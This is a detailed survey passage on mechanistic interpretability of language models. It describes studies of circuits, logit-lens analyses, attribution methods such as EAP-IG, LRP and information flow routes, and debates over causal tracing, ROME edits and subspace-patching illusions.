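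In Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, Ellie Pavlick says she wants something she "can grab within the neural network" that represents, say, an apple. She wants it to play a causal role, connecting certain inputs to certain outputs and not to others. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind. Image classifiers learned invented names such as "dax" for arrangements of shapes, where each name depended on the shape, the layout and the type of line. The researchers never trained the networks on these three properties separately, but the networks represented each one separately and reused it across names. The researchers could also remove a network's representation of shape without harming its representation of layout.

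### Adding a vector to find a capital

A model might name the capital of Poland through associations specific to Poland, or it might have one operation that turns any country into its capital. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found evidence of a shared operation in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers (numbered from 0). They gave it one solved example, the capital of Somalia, then asked about Poland and applied the logit lens at the last token:

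1. In the early layers, the top word had nothing to do with the question.
2. From layer 15 to layer 18, the top word was "Poland".
3. At layer 19, the feed-forward layer added a vector to the residual stream, and the top word became "Warsaw".
4. The remaining layers left "Warsaw" on top.

If the added vector $o$ means "capital of", it should work on other countries too:

$$x_{\text{Poland}} + o \approx x_{\text{Warsaw}} \qquad x_{\text{China}} + o \approx x_{\text{Beijing}}$$

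To test this, the researchers wrote prompts that repeat random words, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally predict "China" next, and nothing in the text suggests capitals. When they replaced the outputs of the last few feed-forward layers with the saved vector, the model predicted "Beijing".

Across all countries, the vector raised the right capital from about 10th place to 3rd on average, but put it first only 21.3% of the time. It had no real effect for about 37% of the countries, and for Armenia it produced "Vienna". Similar vectors put the right word first in 53.5% of cases for capitalising a word and 7.8% for forming the past tense. In the Quanta interview, Pavlick describes a single vector that retrieves Paris for France and Warsaw for Poland, but the results across all countries are less consistent. The vector clearly carries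 something general about capitals, but it often isn't enough to retrieve the right one.

The mechanism also seems limited to one-to-one relations. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of it for a country's official language, which several countries may share. Older word vectors had the same limitation. (Northeastern's function vectors, which come from attention heads, can handle relations that no fixed offset could.) In the larger GPT-J, the method worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for naming capital cities and forming the past tense.

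The feed-forward layers matter much less when the answer is already in the prompt. The researchers removed 24 of them from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 17 points when the model only had to copy a colour word from the prompt, and by 73 points, to 1%, when it also had to capitalise the word.

This account differs from Geva's, in which attention extracts the finished answer from an enriched subject. Merullo and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two, though they didn't test it. If the model hasn't enriched the subject, attention may copy the plain name, which later feed-forward layers then convert into the answer.

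### The same heads in two tasks

If a model used a different circuit for every task, a full list of circuits might be no easier to understand than the model itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) therefore compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first is indirect object identification, for which other researchers had already found a circuit in GPT-2 Small. If a text mentions Matthew and Robert and then continues "Robert gave a ring to", the model should answer "Matthew". In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt includes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model should name the colour of the pencil.

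The researchers used path patching, a version of activation patching in which only chosen later components receive the changed activation. The two circuits turned out to have similar steps:

| Step | Names | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" | "pencil" |
| Use the repetition to direct attention | Inhibition heads steer attention away from "Robert" | Content gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
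| Copy a word | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

The two circuits contained 32 attention heads in total and shared 25 of them (78%). Of the other seven, the names task used the three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever word it attends to, and the colours task used the three content gatherers.

GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name in the first task, but it got only 49.6% of the colours right. It always chose one of the three colours in the question, so its errors came from choosing the wrong one. The three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only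 the negative mover gave 78.1%.

The researchers had to know the wrong answers to do this, so the higher accuracy partly reflects information they supplied. The behaviour of the mover heads, which they did not change directly, is better evidence. After the change, these heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the circuit for names predicts.

Both tasks end with copying a word from the prompt, which makes some overlap less surprising. Merullo and colleagues point out that a known circuit for comparing numbers has almost nothing in common with the one for names. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) accepts that models can reuse circuits but warns against assuming that they do so in a new setting. In its experiment, attention heads chosen using symbolic problems also affected answers to problems in ordinary language. But both kinds of problem required a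 yes or no, so the shared heads may only have helped to output that answer.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

If a model uses different mechanisms to recall facts and to copy from the prompt, the two can conflict. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied such conflicts by pairing 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" The Pythia and GPT-2 models gave the true capital more often when the country or the false capital was common in the training data. Larger models also gave the memorized capital more often than smaller ones.

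To find attention heads that favour one answer, the researchers compared each head's output $h$ with the unembedding vectors of the two cities:

$$(e_{\text{Warsaw}} - e_{\text{London}}) \cdot h$$

A head that usually gives a positive value is a "memory head", and one that usually gives a negative value is an "in-context head". In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the researchers then multiplied one memory head's contribution by −0.7, so if it had added 2 points to Warsaw's lead, it would now subtract 1.4. The share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share from memory fell from 43% to 4%. Increasing the share from memory was harder, since strengthening the same head raised it only to 50%.

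The attention head mostly promotes geographical words, and the intervention failed on CounterFact, Northeastern's dataset of false statements on many subjects. Yu and colleagues concluded that the head handles a particular kind of knowledge and doesn't generally determine whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the behavioural experiments on 31 models and added five other relations, such as athletes and their sports. Larger models again relied more on memory overall. The effect of a country's frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models but vanished in the two largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because they were trained on enough text to learn even rarely mentioned countries well. Rewording the question changed the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Further training after the main phase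 had inconsistent effects. On capitals, it raised reliance on memory by 41 points in one version of Ministral and lowered it by 10 in Qwen3.

Fouilhé and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which memory heads and context heads switched roles after slight changes to the conflict. So the original experiment found an effective way to control one model on one type of prompt, but probably not a general mechanism.

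### Gates in working memory

Pavlick's work with Michael Frank, a computational neuroscientist at Brown, compares a network with a theory of how the brain holds several pieces of information and updates one without disturbing the others. According to the theory, groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex act as separate memory addresses, and the basal ganglia and thalamus control access to them. An input gate determines what enters an address, and an output gate determines which address is read.

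Frank gives an example in the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Carney researchers show that large language model AIs can reproduce mechanisms*. A text message asks you to book dinner for six, mentions that Mary is gluten-free, and asks you to buy groceries. You store the two requests separately, and later recall Mary's diet when choosing the restaurant but not when buying the groceries.

Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, turned a laboratory test of this ability into text. There are two registers, each holding one symbol. At each step, the network has to say whether a new symbol matches the one in the named register. An instruction then determines whether the new symbol replaces the old one. Suppose register 0 starts with D and register 1 with C:

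| Step | Instruction | Register | New symbol | Right answer | Registers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store | 0 | E | different | 0: E, 1: C |
| 2 | store | 1 | C | same | 0: E, 1: C |
| 3 | ignore | 1 | D | different | 0: E, 1: C |
| 4 | ignore | 0 | E | same | 0: E, 1: C |

The researchers trained a very small transformer on this task. It had two layers, each with two attention heads, and no feed-forward layers. It reached 100% accuracy on new sequences, while the best shortcut they tried reached 80%.

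An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. The first layer combined each step's instruction, register and symbol into one vector. In the second layer, the keys acted like input gates, since steps marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention and steps marked "ignore" only 0.4%. The queries acted like output gates, because they selected steps with the right register.

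The researchers confirmed both roles with path patching. Changing "store" to "ignore" in step 1 would leave D in register 0, so the answer at step 4 should become "different". When they patched in only the keys for step 1 from the changed sequence, the network's answer did become "different". When they patched in the query at step 4 from a sequence that named register 1, the network compared E with C. Both kinds of patch worked on every test example.

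They then trained 20 more networks from different random starting points. Five got every answer right, and three of these passed both patching tests completely before training was half over. The other fifteen got 94% to 99.99% of the answers right, but many did poorly on the patching tests, with scores as low as 49%. Gating therefore seems to correlate with reliable performance, but a network can do almost as well without it.

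The network resembles the brain in function. Traylor and colleagues compared it with computational models of gating and didn't use brain recordings. Every transformer separates keys from queries, so this kind of solution was easy to learn. A transformer can also look back at the whole sequence, so a closed "input gate" only makes later steps ignore an item, which stays in memory. The researchers trained the network on millions of examples and didn't test it with more registers or unfamiliar symbols. Frank suggests that ChatGPT uses similar gates when a user corrects it, but a four-head network trained on one task is weak evidence for that.

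### From mechanisms to minds

In her 2023 article, Pavlick argues that language models could be plausible models of how people understand language. She distinguishes performance (what a system gets right) from competence (the knowledge and processes behind it). Whether a model passes or fails a logic test doesn't settle whether it has symbols, so researchers have to examine its internal workings before they can claim or rule out a resemblance to people. She acknowledged at the time that there was little evidence of logical inference or variable binding, which links a role to whatever currently fills it. The registers in the gating study are a small example of binding.

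Bender and Koller object that language models can't learn meaning from text alone. *Language writ large* emphasises that the models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity to connect words with things through the senses and action. Mollo and Millière (2023) describe how language models have revived the old question of grounding in symbolic AI, now for systems that compute with vectors.

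Pavlick offers two answers. First, on some theories, a word's meaning comes mainly from its role in thought and inference. The phrase "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" means something although it doesn't yet refer to anyone. Second, if meaning does require a link to the world, that link can pass through other people. Pavlick's readers can refer to her grandmother Jean without having met her, because Pavlick had met her. A model trained on people's writing might be linked to the world in the same way.

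Her group also tested how much of the structure of colour a model can learn from text. They gave language models the numerical codes for some colours and asked them to name others. Given the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, the largest models could name distant colours such as navy well above chance, though far from perfectly. The models might have memorised the codes, so the researchers also shifted them all, for example by pairing "yellow" with the code for green. The models still did well, so they must encode something about how colours relate to one another. But someone who thinks the meaning of "red" includes what red looks like will not be persuaded that the models understand the word. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

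Another objection is that two systems can do the same thing in different ways. Serre and Pavlick largely agree in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025). Ptolemy predicted the planets' movements accurately with a false theory. Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, sometimes did well even without information about the task, which no person could do. The gating study also supports the objection, since networks with nearly the same accuracy gave very different results in the patching tests.

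Pavlick replies that a mechanism found in a model is a candidate theory of the brain that researchers can test. If people store relations between concepts as GPT-2 seems to store capitals, simple linear operations on recorded brain activity should recover them. Serre and Pavlick think such tests are useful even if the brain turns out to work differently. Models may also lead to simpler theories of human learning. In *Large Language Models as Cognitive Models* (2024), Pavlick describes a study with Frank and Jacob Russin on how the order of examples affects learning. People learn rule-like tasks better when similar examples are grouped together, and other tasks better when the examples are shuffled. Psychologists usually explain these two effects by different mechanisms, but language models show both effects.

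This position is more modest, and easier to defend, than treating the models as plausible accounts of human understanding. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*, Pavlick calls it "extremely unlikely" that AI does exactly what people do, but also "pretty unlikely" that the two have nothing in common. She told Quanta Magazine that asking whether or not a model has meaning takes the conversation in the wrong direction, and that she would rather give a precise account of its behaviour for others to evaluate. Serre and Pavlick acknowledge that there is still little evidence that current models of neural activity and behaviour have captured the brain's real mechanisms.

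## Continental Europe: linguistics, attribution and formal criticism

By 2017, some years before Pavlick's studies of transformers, researchers at the University of Amsterdam were asking whether networks follow step-by-step procedures. They are among a scattered set of continental groups that use similar methods but have no common programme. Most came from language research, and they test models on the kinds of sentences linguists use, such as those where a verb must agree with a distant subject. Many have worked on attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs or components that contributed to it. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Grenoble have examined formally whether a successful experiment can single out one explanation.

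The groups differ on how to establish that a component matters. The Amsterdam researchers came to rely on interventions, while those in Barcelona and Berlin trace contributions through an ordinary run of the model.

### Diagnostic classifiers in Amsterdam

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained small recurrent networks on sums with nested brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). The network reads one symbol at a time and could solve the sum in at least two ways. In a recursive strategy, it works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results. In a cumulative strategy, it keeps a running total and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number. The two strategies hold different values along the way:

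| Symbol just read | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Last bracket | −1 | −1 |

The researchers trained linear classifiers, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each sequence of values from the network's internal states. These are probes that test for a whole procedure, not just a label such as "noun". On sums with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the true running totals and at only 0.52 with the recursive values. The match wasn't perfect, because the classifiers did badly on sums whose brackets all open to the right, which should be easy with a strictly cumulative strategy.

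Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) then used such classifiers on a language model in *Under the Hood*, the prize-winning study in which they adjusted the model's states slightly towards the right verb form. They decided where to make these adjustments by training a separate classifier at each word and testing it at all the others, a technique from neuroscience. The model stored the subject's number in one form at the subject and in another, more stable form from there until the verb. When the model later chose the wrong verb form, the number information was often already wrong at the subject.

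Correcting the states there raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense. There were only 41 natural sentences, so the first gain is three more right answers. The second, 18 more out of 369, is better evidence. The experiment showed that the model uses the information the classifier detects. It didn't produce a better model, because the researchers had to supply the right answer to make the correction.

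### How GPT-2 picks a later year

Michael Hanna in Amsterdam later took up circuits. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. Their score is the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones:

$$\sum_{y>32} p_y - \sum_{y\le 32} p_y$$

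GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts with different events and years.

To find the circuit, they used path patching with a second prompt in which the war began in 1701. A component that receives "01" should push the output towards all years after 01, including the wrong ones up to 32, so the score falls if that component matters to the task. Working backwards from the output, they found the last four feed-forward layers (8 to 11, counting from 0) and seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9. The heads copy the start year to the last position. Layer 8 mostly passes information to the later layers, layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of years after the start year, and layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the next fifty years.

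The ten most important neurons in layer 10 together produce a rough version of "greater than". No single neuron makes the comparison, because the right pattern of scores depends on the start year. As in Geva's account, each neuron adds one fixed pattern, and only its strength varies.

To test the whole circuit, the researchers fed the "1701" prompt to the entire model except along the circuit's own connections. The score was 72.7%, which they give as 89.5% of the full model's. When they instead fed that prompt only along the circuit's connections, the score fell to −36.6%. So the circuit is nearly sufficient for this task, and the model can't do it without the circuit.

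The circuit also works for some other prompts. On price ranges, it recovered 88.9% of performance by itself. But if the prompt says that a war *ended* in 1732 and *started* in "17", GPT-2 uses the same circuit and wrongly picks a later year. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32. GPT-2 therefore has a mechanism that works in several contexts, but not a general ability to compare numbers. The researchers also found that the vectors for the years lay in numerical order, a possible explanation, but removing the dimensions that showed this order made little difference. Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues at ETH Zurich studied exact arithmetic in the same year.

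### Matching components is not matching behaviour

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between components. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced and the Technion group later built on, estimates the effect of patching each of them. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the normal prompt.

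The estimate fails where the loss is flat. In an invented example, the loss is $\max(0,\ 2.5 - z)$, where the activation $z$ is 5 normally and 0 when corrupted. Patching raises the loss from 0 to 2.5, but the slope at 5 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by borrowing integrated gradients, a method for attributing predictions to input words. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts, and five are enough in practice. In the example, the slope is −1 at $z = 1$ and 2, and 0 at 3, 4 and 5. The average is −0.4, so the score is (0 − 5) × (−0.4) = 2, close to the true 2.5. The real method blends the two prompts' input vectors and computes the activations from the blend, rather than blending the activations directly.

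On six tasks, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, and often much more so. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits didn't work at all until they had 1,000 connections, partly because EAP undervalued an essential connection from the input to the first feed-forward layer. But EAP-IG doesn't fully replace patching. In choosing between two names, its circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from real patching passed 80%.

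Earlier researchers had judged EAP by how many components its circuits shared with circuits found by hand, and it did well by that measure. Hanna and colleagues showed why this can mislead. They compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming an item's category (diamonds are gems). The two circuits shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit recovered 61% of performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. Very high or very low overlap does predict behaviour fairly well, but many interesting comparisons fall in between. By this standard, the interventions in the Brown group's study of two tasks are better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 25 attention heads the tasks shared.

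### Circuits over training and across model sizes

Saphra and her co-authors warn that a circuit found in one finished model may be incidental to that model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. Abilities and the attention heads that support them appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. For instance, heads that copy a name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

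The individual heads kept changing during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, yet the model remained good at the task. The researchers therefore measured how much of the effect at each step of the names circuit still passed through the expected types of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, and it didn't shift dramatically. Larger models used much the same steps but more components.

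This is encouraging for anyone who studies small models to learn about large ones. But the researchers tracked the method itself for only one task, in one family of models, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

### Is grammar separate from other abilities?

Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain has a language network that responds to both grammar and word meaning but not to arithmetic or reasoning about other people's beliefs. Mahowald and colleagues proposed that language models might work better with a similar division between "formal" skills (getting the language right) and "functional" ones (using it to reason or recall facts). *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tested whether training already produces this division.

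They chose five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and ten tasks. The formal tasks included subject–verb agreement and forming the plural of invented words ("one trult, two trults"). The functional ones included greater-than, naming capitals and tracking which object is in which box. For each model and task, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of performance, typically 1–3% of the model's connections. Then they compared every pair of circuits by their shared connections and by how well each circuit did the other's task.

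| Circuits compared | Median overlap of connections | Median performance on the other's task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlap between circuits gives little support to the hypothesis of a separate language network. Circuits for formal tasks share few connections even with one another, and much of what all the circuits share is a "backbone" of feed-forward layers. The last column seems to support the hypothesis more. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group, and the separation was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons.

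Hanna and colleagues give more weight to performance, because performance depends on whether two circuits share the connections that matter most. That seems right, but a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, far less than a single network for all of grammar would recover. Large circuits also tend to do better on other tasks simply because they contain more of the model.

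### Tracing a prediction back through the model

Researchers at Groningen and Tilburg have concentrated on how a model's prediction depends on the words before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) from Barcelona, Groningen and Meta, gives the example of a model that prefers "has" to "have" after "A report about the Impressionists". One way to explain this preference is to measure how sensitive the difference between the two verbs' scores is to each earlier word. Explaining the score for "has" alone would mix up grammar with everything else that makes the word likely.

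Attention weights alone don't show how much each word contributes to a head's output, because they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. If a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a vector of length 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 to a vector of length 2, the second contributes five times as much. Several groups, including Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues at Tilburg, have therefore developed better measures of how each layer mixes information between words. Ferrando and colleagues report that such measures were more faithful than gradients or removing words on standard classification tests. The usual way of combining these measures across layers, which came from Amsterdam, has drawn criticism for its simple assumptions.

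In Barcelona, Javier Ferrando extended this approach to the whole model. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the final vector and work backwards, keeping only the connections that contributed much to each sum. If a vector $y$ is the sum of several parts $z_j$, the importance of a part is proportional to

$$\max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\big)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose $y = (4, 2)$ is the sum of $(3, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$. The formula gives 5 and 1, so the larger part gets 83% of the importance. One ordinary run of the model is enough. On 50 examples of the names task, this took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automatic patching method, and it recovered most of the attention heads in the known circuit.

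It also found several generic heads outside that circuit, which mattered about as much on the comparison prompts. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses the method alongside path patching to compare languages, reports that it needs no matched pairs of prompts but tends to find larger and more generic circuits.

Ferrando and Voita used their method to criticise the greater-than study. The same heads were just as important with the "1701" prompt, which also requires a later year, but less important with "1700". So the result of patching depends on the chosen comparison, as it did with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. I don't think this refutes the circuit, because Hanna and his co-authors chose "01" to change the number that the model compares, and the heads that carry this number should be active with either prompt. Patching shows what makes the difference between two prompts, while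 information flow routes show what contributes to a single prediction. A large contribution may still make no difference to the answer, so researchers have to remove a head before they can claim that it is necessary.

The Berlin approach, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), is older. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. It starts with the output score as a stock of "relevance" and hands it back layer by layer without losing any:

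$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = f(x)$$

If a neuron has 5 points of relevance and two neurons below it contributed 6 and 4 to its input, they receive 3 and 2 points. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted the method to rank a translation model's attention heads, but the old rules weren't designed for some of the operations in transformers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions applied the rules inside attention and didn't pass relevance back through the feed-forward layers.

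Reduan Achtibat, Wojciech Samek and colleagues revived the method in 2024 with AttnLRP, which adapts it to attention throughout a transformer. The method is now also used outside language. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a closely related version to forecasting models and computes all the scores in one backward pass. The rules are still changing, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes that transformer versions also assign relevance to word positions.

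### Do multilingual models pass through English?

Nearly 90% of the text used to train Llama 2 was English, but the model also handles other languages well. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, from EPFL in Lausanne, tested whether it translates everything into English internally. They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so that they could tell the languages apart, and gave the model prompts such as four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur". Then they applied the logit lens at each layer. In the 70-billion-parameter model they found three phases:

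| Layers | Most probable reading |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | No language dominates |
| 41–70 | The English word, "flower" |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word |

The same order appeared when the model filled a gap in a sentence, with no translation involved. The researchers suggest that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language, not even English, but lie closer to English words than to others. Their reason is that, until about layer 70, only a small part of each vector points in directions that affect word scores, and the logit lens can't show the rest. A follow-up, *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), supports this with activation patching. It moves vectors from, for example, a German-to-Italian prompt into a French-to-Chinese prompt about another word, and reports concept representations that are independent of language. Both studies used single words, so they don't show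 whether English also shapes longer answers, for example in their metaphors or cultural assumptions.

A laboratory in Trieste with more than ten members has found a similar phase by a different method. *Geometry, Topology and Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Scale AI Models* (Ansuini, Basile and colleagues, 2025) describes its work on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to describe a cloud of activation vectors. This number changes sharply between layers, and the researchers use it to identify a phase in which the model forms abstract representations of language. They also found that examples in a prompt lead a model to group questions by subject in its early layers, while fine-tuning separates the answers in later ones. Because the geometry of activations doesn't show what the model uses, as the Northeastern study of months on a circle showed, the Trieste researchers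 also intervene on models. They are now looking for the attention heads that determine whether a model relies on its stored knowledge or on what a picture shows.

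## When does an intervention count as an explanation?

Nearly all of these groups now intervene on models, but they disagree about what a successful intervention proves. The table lists each standard with the tradition that relies on it most, though most groups use more than one standard.

| Standard | Tradition | What researchers have to show | How a wrong explanation could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
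| A controlled linguistic test | Technion and Tel Aviv | They can read or remove a property, and a trivial alternative does worse | The control may miss the real alternative |
| A successful edit | Northeastern | Changing one part changes the right outputs and no others | The part may override the mechanism without belonging to it |
| A matched causal model | Stanford | Swaps in the network give the answers that the causal model predicts | The search may create the match, or several models may match |
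| A compact formula | MIT (Tegmark) | A short formula predicts the network's numbers | Another formula may fit nearly as well |
| Agreement among several kinds of neural evidence | Researchers close to neuroscience | Recordings, interventions and comparisons point to the same mechanism | The methods may share a blind spot |

### Edits work where tracing finds nothing

The Northeastern researchers successfully edited facts in the layers that causal tracing had picked out, which seemed to confirm that the model stores them there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts where edits succeed for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the model's feed-forward layers. Tracing put many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. They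 then tried to overwrite every fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

A score of 1 means the edited model is certain of the new answer. If facts are easiest to overwrite where the model stores them, editing a layer with a strong tracing effect should give a high score. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero.

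| What predicts the success of a ROME edit | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so the last layer's failures probably account for most of the variation, leaving little for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods, for rephrased prompts and for a second model. Hase and colleagues also changed the task to make it more like tracing, for example by erasing the fact or forcing the model to give the right answer when noise hides the subject. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

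This may be because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If layers 16 to 20 supply most of the signal for "Paris", an edit at layer 6 can still write a "Rome" signal strong enough to outweigh it. Hase and colleagues similarly propose that many layers could store a fact, though only some happen to.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" still presents causal tracing as useful, because tracing showed that the last token of the subject matters, and edits work better there than at other tokens. The paper argues that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where one can best change what the model says about it. If an edit also correctly changes the model's answers about what follows from the fact, that is good evidence that the edited layer can control the fact, but not that the layer held it beforehand.

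### A dormant pathway

Swapping a single direction in activation space, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, looks more precise than editing a whole layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a swap can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden units and then adds them up with different weights:

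$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

Unit 3 does all the work. Unit 1 varies with the input but can't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero. Now run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5:

| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
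| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching unit 3. The two runs differ along that direction only because of unit 1, but the patch spreads the difference over units 1 and 2, which activates unit 2. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores its number along that direction.

A transformer's feed-forward layers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity can't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a direction that encodes which name came first in the task where the model must choose between two names. They searched a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual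 stream just after it.

| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant heads don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

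The direction in the feed-forward layer depends mostly on activity that can't normally affect anything, while the one in the residual stream doesn't. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is probably their best evidence, since a layer with random weights can't have learned anything about names.

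They used the same idea to explain Hase and colleagues' result. In a range of middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the part of that direction that can't reach the output. ROME can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

The Stanford group rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the test to unit 3 of the copying network, which both sides accept as the right answer. They removed the part of unit 3's direction that can't affect the output and patched along the rest. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject unit 3.

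However, that calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch, brings the output back to 5. The same happens with the suspicious direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues point out that one could rotate the hidden units so that the suspicious direction takes over the role of unit 3. They call such a direction illusory in GPT-2 only because they treat attention heads and feed-forward layers as real boundaries.

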